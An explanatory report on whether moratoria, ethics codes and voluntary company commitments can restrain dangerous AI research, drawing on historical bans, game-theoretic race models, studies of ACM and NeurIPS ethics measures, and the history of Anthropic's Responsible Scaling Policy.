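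A moratorium can also protect a negotiation by stopping something that each state finds tempting and that would provoke the others, such as testing bombs while diplomats discuss a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, resumed in 1961 and still agreed a partial ban in 1963. By 2016 every nuclear power except North Korea was observing a moratorium, although the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 had never come into force. This suggests that rivals can keep to a halt, but Herzog and Parson note that governments may have lost interest in testing because they had learned to check their weapons without it.

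When opponents consider an activity wrong in itself, evidence about its risks rarely ends the dispute. Scientists advising the whaling commission repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without driving them extinct, but opponents attacked the methods or raised other objections. A halt on AGI research would probably draw support from both people who worry about the risk and people who object on principle. These groups could easily disagree about when to lift the prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence, because the statement doesn't specify how to measure the scientific consensus or public support that would end it.

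In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people could have pursued but delayed or never built. His examples include a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned, an early Soviet internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. The reasons included cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and, in a few cases, worry about the risks. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This case gives some support to tsvibt's claim that a ban can slow work even if people could evade it, although a sawmill is much harder to hide than a computer program.

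Restraint came more easily when a technology's benefits were distant and uncertain, it produced nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution controlled it, and the public disliked it. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI, and he does not conclude that a halt is likely.

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and his advice depends on how AI develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks governments could borrow from nuclear controls. If it poses little risk, they could largely leave it to its developers, as with the Internet, whose developers set technical standards by consensus. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers norms and trusted scientific bodies, as in genetic engineering, to controls like those on encryption. He expects a moratorium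 on AI research to fail unless people first agree on the risks, and notes that many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored it.

Agreement may matter less than he suggests. The consensus on encryption broke down as businesses began to need strong codes, so commercial demand may have caused both the disagreement and the failure of the controls.

### Which cases the studies include

Herzog and Parson considered only moratoria that had taken effect since about 1950 and had attracted wide debate and an adequate literature. This leaves out proposals that never took effect, which are common. They counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone. Suppose a hundred groups propose a moratorium, twelve get one, and eight of the twelve work. A study of the twelve would find a success rate of two in three, but a new proposal would have only an 8% chance of leading to a moratorium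 that works. The study is therefore more useful for designing a moratorium than for predicting whether there will be one on AI research.

Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his list can refute the claim that people always build what they can, but it can't show how often they hold back. He argues that the list is too short because abandoned technologies leave few records. He is probably right, but some abandoned projects would never have worked, so abandoning them took no restraint.

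Vermeer chose his four technologies because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. His results also depend on where he draws the boundaries of each case. He counts the recombinant DNA moratorium as a success and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar, but the moratorium's record looks much worse if the case includes the Soviet weapons laboratories.

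### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Whether a rule on research can work depends mostly on three properties of the technology. Outsiders must be able to identify the dangerous knowledge or work. It also helps if people cannot reach the same result by another route, and if the work needs facilities that are hard to hide.

| | Can outsiders identify it? | Are there other routes? | Does it need conspicuous facilities? |
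|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly, by the material | Many to a design, few to the material | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Rarely, since vaccine work uses the same germs | Yes, many agents | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes, by the type of experiment | Few at the time | No |
| Strong encryption | Yes, by the length of the key | Yes, including foreign suppliers | No |
| Large AI training runs | Roughly, by the compute | Yes, as better methods need less compute | Yes, at present |
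| Small-scale research on AI methods | Rarely | Probably many | No |

Nuclear weapons require the most conspicuous facilities of any technology in the table, and controls on them have worked better than controls on biological weapons or encryption. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research held even though the research didn't need such facilities, but it lasted only months and scientists gave up little by complying. There are too few cases to tell how much each property contributed.

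Biologists in 1974 could easily identify the dangerous experiments. Herzog and Parson explain that the main danger was an escape from the laboratory, and scientists could study containment without doing the risky experiments. Dangerous experiments are harder to identify in climate engineering because a harmless test differs from a dangerous one only in scale. AI research has the same problem, since a developer may not learn what a larger model can do until it has trained one. For climate engineering, Parson and David Keith proposed a moratorium above a high limit and free research below a low one, with the rules for the gap between them left for later. Legislators could set two compute limits in the same way, although these would still miss a doctoral student working with eight chips.

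Knowledge is hard to control if people can rediscover it. Vermeer points out that a determined country could work out nuclear secrets without stealing them, which is why non-proliferation came to focus on material, tests and missiles. A ban on one AI method might similarly push researchers towards another, though switching may be slow. Maas gives the example of neural networks, the basis of current AI, which may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured programs that manipulated symbols.

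If that is right, hardware may be harder to replace than ideas, and large training runs currently need a lot of hardware. The historical comparison therefore supports limits on large training runs more than a ban on small-scale research into algorithms. But Vermeer warns that controls on equipment may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

### Models of a race

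No past case shows how AI developers would behave if much more were at stake. Game theorists study this by assuming what each party wants and calculating what it would then do.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When μ is small, capability matters little and a team can win by choosing less safety.

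Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, they keep full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance.

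Information about capability usually raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if the teams know nothing about capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas teams without this information cannot tell when the race is close.

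More teams usually increase the risk too, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results are a reason to be cautious about telling rivals how advanced each of them is. They are less relevant to inspections to enforce a halt, because the teams in this model cannot agree to stop.

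### Would a state accept a halt?

Models of AI races between states reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they account for the harm from a catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The definition has no term for catastrophe, so a state that cares only about security in this sense always races, and safety falls to the minimum.

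In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both states. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, their formulas imply that two equally capable states competing for a winner-take-all prize both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, but races if it does not. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser instead gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

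A state that takes the risk of extinction seriously could easily put C above 8.9. But when both states pause in this model, one of them still obtains superintelligence safely. The model therefore describes slower, more careful development, and the result may not hold for a ban under which nobody obtains superintelligence. The 15% figure is estimated from surveys of researchers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.

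Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do serious harm. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the safety summit at Bletchley Park and an American executive order of October 2023. Polls and summits are weak evidence of what a government would give up, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Sanctions and voluntary commitments

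In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues asked when punishing risky development does more good than harm. In their model, careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones skip the precautions and move faster. A careless winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Developers tend to copy whoever does best.

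If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the formulas give three ranges of risk. When the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers choose safety without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, they neglect safety, although the group would do better if everyone took care. Below 33%, the group does better if everyone takes the risk. Blanket sanctions help in the middle range, but in the lowest range they suppress useful work, and a regulator may not know which range a new technology is in.

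Han and colleagues propose a voluntary commitment as a remedy. It takes effect only if both developers agree, and if one signs and then cuts corners on safety, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to sign, but its rival is then free to race as well. In their simulations, this avoided over-regulation and produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone.

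This is not evidence for codes of conduct without penalties, because developers who voluntarily sign are penalised if they break their promise. The finding about over-regulation also applies poorly to AGI. A 30% risk of disaster is acceptable in the model only because the careless developer loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

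| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without enforcement, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back.

Now suppose an inspector has probability q of catching a developer that races, and imposes a penalty F on any developer it catches. If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and an average of 5 − qF for racing, so A does better by holding back when qF exceeds 2. If the inspector catches one breach in four, F must exceed 8, which is more than the whole prize. If the inspector catches one in twenty, F must exceed 40.

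A code of conduct usually fails to deter racing because its penalty is too small. If every breach becomes public and the embarrassment lowers the developer's payoff by 1, racing alone still yields 4, more than the 3 it would get if nobody raced. More transparency cannot help in this case, because detection is already certain.

A code can work if the developers have less to gain from racing. If a lone racer gets only 2, perhaps because it fears a disaster, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They then only need to reassure each other, and a public pledge may be enough. The biologists of 1974 were probably close to this position.

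A ban can in principle impose a large enough penalty, but a half-enforced ban may give one developer a clear lead. If qF is 1.5, racing against a developer that holds back yields 3.5, so it is still worthwhile. Racing against another racer yields −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for holding back. In the stable outcome, one developer races and the other does not, so the lead goes to whichever developer is more willing to break the ban.

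Penalties also have practical limits, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no court can force a foreign government to comply by fining it. If enforcers cannot raise F, they have to catch more breaches or make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for agreements that give the first defector as small a lead as possible. Suppose B resumes work as soon as it catches A, which reduces A's payoff from 5 to 1. At q = 0.25, A's average payoff from racing is then 4 before any penalty, and F needs to exceed only 4. If q is above one half, the threat to resume is enough to deter A without a penalty.

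That threat works only if B can respond before A's lead becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another two-party model, therefore calculates how long the trailing side has to respond, after allowing for the delay in carrying out its response.

Inspections can also backfire late in a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), inspections can stop the race while both sides are far from AGI. But if the side that is behind learns that its rival has nearly finished, it may release an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The proposed remedy is to share the prize. In the worked example, if a lone racer got 4 instead of 5, F would again need to exceed only 4 at q = 0.25.

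### What the models leave out

The payoffs in the worked example are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The real payoffs also change over time. If the prize for racing alone grew from 5 to 13 while everything else stayed the same, the penalty needed at q = 0.25 would rise from 8 to 40. Companies deterred by a fine in one year might treat the same fine as an ordinary business expense a few years later.

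If inspectors also wrongly punish 5% of the developers that hold back, obeying the rule becomes less attractive, and the penalty F must exceed 10 instead of 8. The example also assumes that someone can still collect the penalty after the race. A developer that has built a superintelligence and can control it may be too powerful to punish, so enforcement would have to come earlier.

Most of these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and internal rivalries can lead a government to act against its long-term interests. Inside a company, executives may want to race while an engineer refuses to help or reports them. This could raise q without any inspector, and is one way a code of conduct might make a ban easier to enforce.

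The developers in the worked example also know exactly what counts as racing, while the student with eight chips may not know. The models include no payoff for harmless research that a rule discourages, so they cannot show when a penalty is too high.

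## Tests and audits of ethics codes for AI researchers

AI researchers far outnumber the biologists and virologists who paused their own work, so professional bodies, campaigners and conferences have written codes for thousands of strangers. Unlike most bans, a few of these codes have been tested directly. One team ran a controlled experiment, and another analysed the ethics statements in every paper a major conference accepted in one year.

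### Two codes and their penalties

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. They produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which have since collected 5,720 signatures.

Four of them bear on dangerous research. Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Developers should plan for catastrophic risks and reduce them in proportion to the expected harm. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". People should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

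None of the principles rules out a line of research. The one on self-improving systems comes closest by calling for strict measures, but each laboratory can decide what counts as strict. The document sets no penalty for a breach and names nobody to judge one. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the principles as vague and as the work of an invited group with financial interests in AI. They ask, for example, what would count as the "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers that one principle recommends. The institute itself seems to have been disappointed with the results. In its 2023 letter calling for a pause, it cited the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to its importance, and complained that this was not happening.

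The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, has a code with more detail and some penalties. The version that ACM (2018) adopted requires members to avoid harm, report signs of risk, and consider the public good in research as well as products. It calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its owners must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. The code also says that the best option may be not to build a system if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable.

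These clauses are mostly about systems that people will use. The doctoral student who tests a training method on eight chips deploys nothing and cannot predict what others will build with it. Under the code, she should think about the public good, but the decision is hers. According to its own text, the code is a basis for ethical judgement and not an algorithm.

The ACM code's duty to avoid harm leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In one of the fictional cases that ACM published with the code, a security team writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminal services on a web host's network. ACM considers the attack consistent with the duty as long as the team limits the damage to innocent customers. This reasoning is sensible, but a researcher who expects AGI to cure diseases could justify building it the same way.

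ACM can punish members who break the code. Under the procedure ACM had online in 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach, and the chair of the ethics committee could decline to pursue it. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment, through a ban on attending conferences or publishing in ACM journals, to expulsion. If a case went to a hearing before ACM's full council, three-quarters of all council members had to vote for a penalty. The procedure has since changed, and appeals now go to ACM's Appeals Committee.

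These penalties would hurt a professor who publishes with ACM. They would matter much less to an engineer at an AI company who has never joined. ACM also does not run NeurIPS, the conference where many machine learning researchers most want to publish. It keeps its ethics proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, which protects people against false accusations. But secrecy weakens the deterrent, because a code relies heavily on embarrassment to deter people. Communications of the ACM reports that some people want the society to disclose more of its findings. Until it does, outsiders can't count how often, if ever, it has punished anyone for dangerous research.

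### An experiment on the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading the code affects people's choices. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professional developers with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. A randomly chosen half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other half learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

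The researchers took most of the vignettes from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Two resembled real scandals, one over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests and the other over an engineer who took code home from Waymo, a self-driving car company. For the final set, they favoured vignettes that had divided a small pilot group, because people don't need a code to answer an easy question.

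The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. In the vignette resembling the Waymo case, 84% of professionals said they would stay late at the office rather than copy data to a personal drive, both among those who had seen the code (41 of 49) and among those who had not (47 of 56).

However, the study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. If professionals without the code split evenly on a vignette, a rough calculation suggests that the code would have to change the answers of about 27 people in every hundred for a study of this size to detect the effect 80% of the time. If it changed the answers of ten in every hundred, the study would miss the effect more than 80% of the time. Among the students, 44% of those without the code and 28% of those with it chose the first option in the vignette on user data, and even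 that difference was not statistically significant.

The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment shows that the code added little to a general appeal to ethics. It doesn't show how either group would have answered without that appeal.

A questionnaire also records what people say they would do when no promotion or job is at stake, which could bias the result in either direction. Participants may have given respectable answers with or without the code, so it had nothing to improve. In a real dispute, an engineer might use the code to justify a refusal to a manager, an effect that a few minutes alone with a web page would not reveal. The study also could not detect the effect of a code that teachers and colleagues keep referring to over years. None of the vignettes was about whether to pursue a dangerous line of research.

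Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list several in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service (NC State, 2018) that ACM's effort to keep its code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession needed to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

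In the vignette about emissions software, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating program, while some of the others said they would. Perhaps people learn more from a memorable scandal than from a principle. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

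### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, including possible harm to society. This demanded more of researchers than a code they only had to read. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". The organisers allowed that answer for very theoretical work, and about 10% of all authors effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 24% for papers on optimisation, which includes the mathematics of training, but only 2% for papers on applications. This pattern makes sense if the aim is to protect the users of a medical program, but it is a problem for AGI, because a better general method of training may matter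 more than any single application, and its authors have the most difficulty naming a consequence.

Authors also preferred to write about benefits. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning roughly "positive" and 3.6 meaning roughly "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found much the same when they closely read a sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out harms or declared that there were none. In the sample, 24% of statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. These topics were already familiar, and the loss of human control over advanced AI was not among the main themes.

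A separate survey, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, found that the vast majority of authors who replied had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one hour. This is unsurprising, because authors had to write something but the organisers set no standard of quality, and an author who described a serious danger gained nothing. But 16% of those surveyed had sought outside help, and some of the requirement's supporters valued the thinking it had made them do. Even among theory papers, three-quarters had some kind of statement.

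The longest and most thorough statement that the requirement produced, at 4,337 words, belonged to the paper on GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. By the time the conference met in December, the paper had been online for more than six months and OpenAI was already selling access to the model. The statement did not slow the research, which was among the most influential capabilities work of the decade.

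NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item was whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. The guidance was better, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one extra page, which authors could also use for more results.

Later rules have been similarly undemanding. NeurIPS still required a checklist in 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning required an impact statement that year, but for papers with no unusual consequences it supplied a stock sentence saying, in effect, that the work aims to advance machine learning and that none of its effects needs special mention. The student with eight chips could truthfully use that sentence, even if her method turned out to bring AGI closer.

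### What reviewers could do

NeurIPS also set up an ethics review in 2020. If a paper had strong technical reviews but a reviewer flagged an ethical concern, it went to a pool of 22 specialists. There were 13 such papers, according to the organisers' account, quoted by the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021).

Sources disagree about whether the specialists could get a paper rejected. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reports that reviewers rejected four papers on ethical grounds, and a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society also describes rejection as a possible outcome. But *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) says that nobody could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The most likely explanation is that a weak impact statement could not get a paper rejected in 2020, but the separate ethics review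 could. Even four rejections would be very few compared with the 1,898 papers the conference accepted.

In 2021 NeurIPS conditionally accepted a small number of papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. The same year NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, sent 143 of its 1,797 main submissions to an ethics committee (NAACL, 2021). The committee's chairs first removed papers that reviewers had flagged without good reason. In the end the conference rejected one paper.

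So few rejections could mean that most research was harmless, that authors fixed problems when reviewers pointed them out, or that reviewers were reluctant to refuse good work. The counts alone don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out anyone who chose a different project, or a different conference, because of the review.

A more basic weakness is that conferences review research only after it is finished. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) concluded that ethics review should happen as far as possible before authors submit a paper, and that a conference committee is not the best group to do it. A rejected author may lose prestige but can still spread the findings by posting the paper online the same day.

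*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland) reports that 396 people served as ethics reviewers in 2023, eighteen times as many as in 2020. In 2022, NeurIPS sorted its ethics reviewers by expertise in seven areas, including discrimination, privacy, copyright and other law, plagiarism, and harmful applications such as those that threaten human rights. None of the seven covered a concern of people worried about AGI, which is whether a method makes AI in general more capable. A paper that introduced such a method and used properly licensed data would probably have passed ethics review without a query.

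### Review as a condition of funding

Universities can review research earlier than conferences can, but their existing review boards are poorly suited to this work. Yampolskiy and Fox hoped that boards like those for medical research could control work on AGI. In the United States, these boards protect study participants, and under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge. A project that trains a model on text may have no participants.

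Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers who applied for grants from a large AI programme at the university had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first judged the proposals on scientific merit. A panel of academics from several disciplines then read the risk statements for the proposals the programme wanted to fund, and could send comments and ask for changes. Researchers received no money until the review was complete.

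Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme, reported on its first year in 2021. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a project would affect, dual use, and data that represented some groups poorly. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

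If those answers are accurate, the Stanford review did more than the NeurIPS statement because researchers discussed their projects at the beginning with people who could hold up their funding. A plan is easier to change than a finished paper, and researchers have a motive to take comments seriously when a grant depends on them. The NeurIPS statement was a writing task at the end of the work.

However, the evidence is the researchers' own account, and there was no comparison group. Some might have made the same changes after talking to colleagues. People also tend to be polite about a process run by their own university, particularly if they expect to apply again. Stronger evidence would come from assigning some proposals at random to a later review and asking outside experts to compare the plans without knowing which had already been reviewed. It would also help to know how large the changes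 were, since "influenced the design" could mean adding a paragraph about bias or dropping an experiment.

The panel's purpose was to improve projects, so its record barely tests whether it could stop one. It also had power only over the grant, so a Stanford researcher with other funding could skip the review, as could any company. Private fertility clinics escaped the conditions on federal grants in the same way. In 2020, 39% of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry.

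### Codes and AGI research

Nobody has shown that an ethics code stopped a line of AGI research, but none of these studies was designed to find out, so it may have happened. An audit of published papers would not detect a researcher who chose a safer topic after reading the ACM code. But if a code had ended a whole line of work, there would probably be some sign of it, such as a group that gave up a promising method and explained why. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, wrote that there had been no concerted effort to restrict pure or applied research into general AI, despite the many sets of principles published in the previous few years.

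Defenders of codes can reply that this is the wrong test, because codes work slowly, by establishing what a profession regards as normal and giving legislators language to borrow. Some evidence supports this. Blue and Hogan, although hostile to the Asilomar AI Principles, accept that the principles were among the first of their kind and set the agenda for later ones. Chesterman finds that nearly all the documents written since 2018 agree on six themes: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. The European Union published ethics guidelines in 2019 and a draft law in 2021, and Chinese laws of 2021 and 2022 closely tracked principles that European and international bodies had also adopted. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, copied the Asilomar list.

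The codes came before the laws but may not have caused them, since the same public worries could have produced both. Chesterman also points out that several of the six themes mostly restate duties the law already imposed, such as the duty not to discriminate. The themes that became common to all the codes don't include the principles on self-improving systems and superintelligence, which would have added the most for AGI.

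Critics argue that companies promote codes to delay regulation. If so, a code could make a later law less likely. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg, the biologist behind the 1974 moratorium, who wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards favouring legislation. Its 2017 principles allowed superintelligence if it served everyone. In 2025 it published the statement calling for a prohibition, which more than 106,000 people have signed. A defender of codes could see this as a shared principle slowly becoming a demand for legislation. It is at least as plausible that the institute, which organised the best-known voluntary code on AGI research, no longer thought a voluntary code was enough.

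## What AI companies did after they promised restraint

Several AI companies have made promises more specific than anything in the Asilomar AI Principles, and some said they would stop training under stated conditions. Outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did next, but most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, so it shows more about what they published than about what happened internally.

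### The six-month pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. No leading developer agreed to the six-month pause it requested, and no government imposed one. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, introduced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

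OpenAI's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he had criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and he said OpenAI was still building on GPT-4. The delay probably reflected the company's own schedule, so the absence of a larger training run is poor evidence that the letter worked.

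### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content, but they did not include slowing AI development.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

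A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has some reason to keep the details private. The method can also be too generous, because a company can earn marks for a published policy that its staff ignore.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise much closer to a pause. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

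*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, so outsiders could not tell when the Seoul promise required them to stop. The criteria were stricter than that promise, so the scores do not measure how fully the companies kept it.

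For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a reason to compare its grades with other audits. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness by a different method.

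### How a conditional promise to pause works

Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company would test its models as they improved. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

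Suppose a company expects its next model to reach a dangerous level in January, but its engineers need until March to finish the filters that block dangerous answers. Under such a promise, the company has to wait two months. The prospect of that delay gives managers a reason to fund the filters early, so the promise can improve safety even if no company ever pauses. But if nobody knows how to build the required safeguard, the company has to wait indefinitely.

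The promise worked reasonably well while the safeguards were feasible. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to this misuse without something very like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He led the policy's later revision, so he was well informed but not neutral. He was also unsure whether the result justified the effort.

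Anthropic revised some of the policy's requirements over time. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old text, and that its policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. The policy still lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised.

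Anthropic's version history (2026) also records smaller lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, and the company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay was minor and Anthropic disclosed it, but the company was responsible for writing the rule, judging the breach and deciding to relax it afterwards.

The pause also had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception through successive versions of the policy. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise therefore depended on what rivals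 did, although many people outside the company thought it was unconditional.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but turned some stronger ones, including protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would adopt those if competitors did or if it had a clear lead. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

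Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly and prioritised competition. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

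Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the old policy's next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. He thought pausing alone would probably look like crying wolf. The company also argued that it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its influence on safety. In models of an AI race, the same incentive leads developers to cut precautions.

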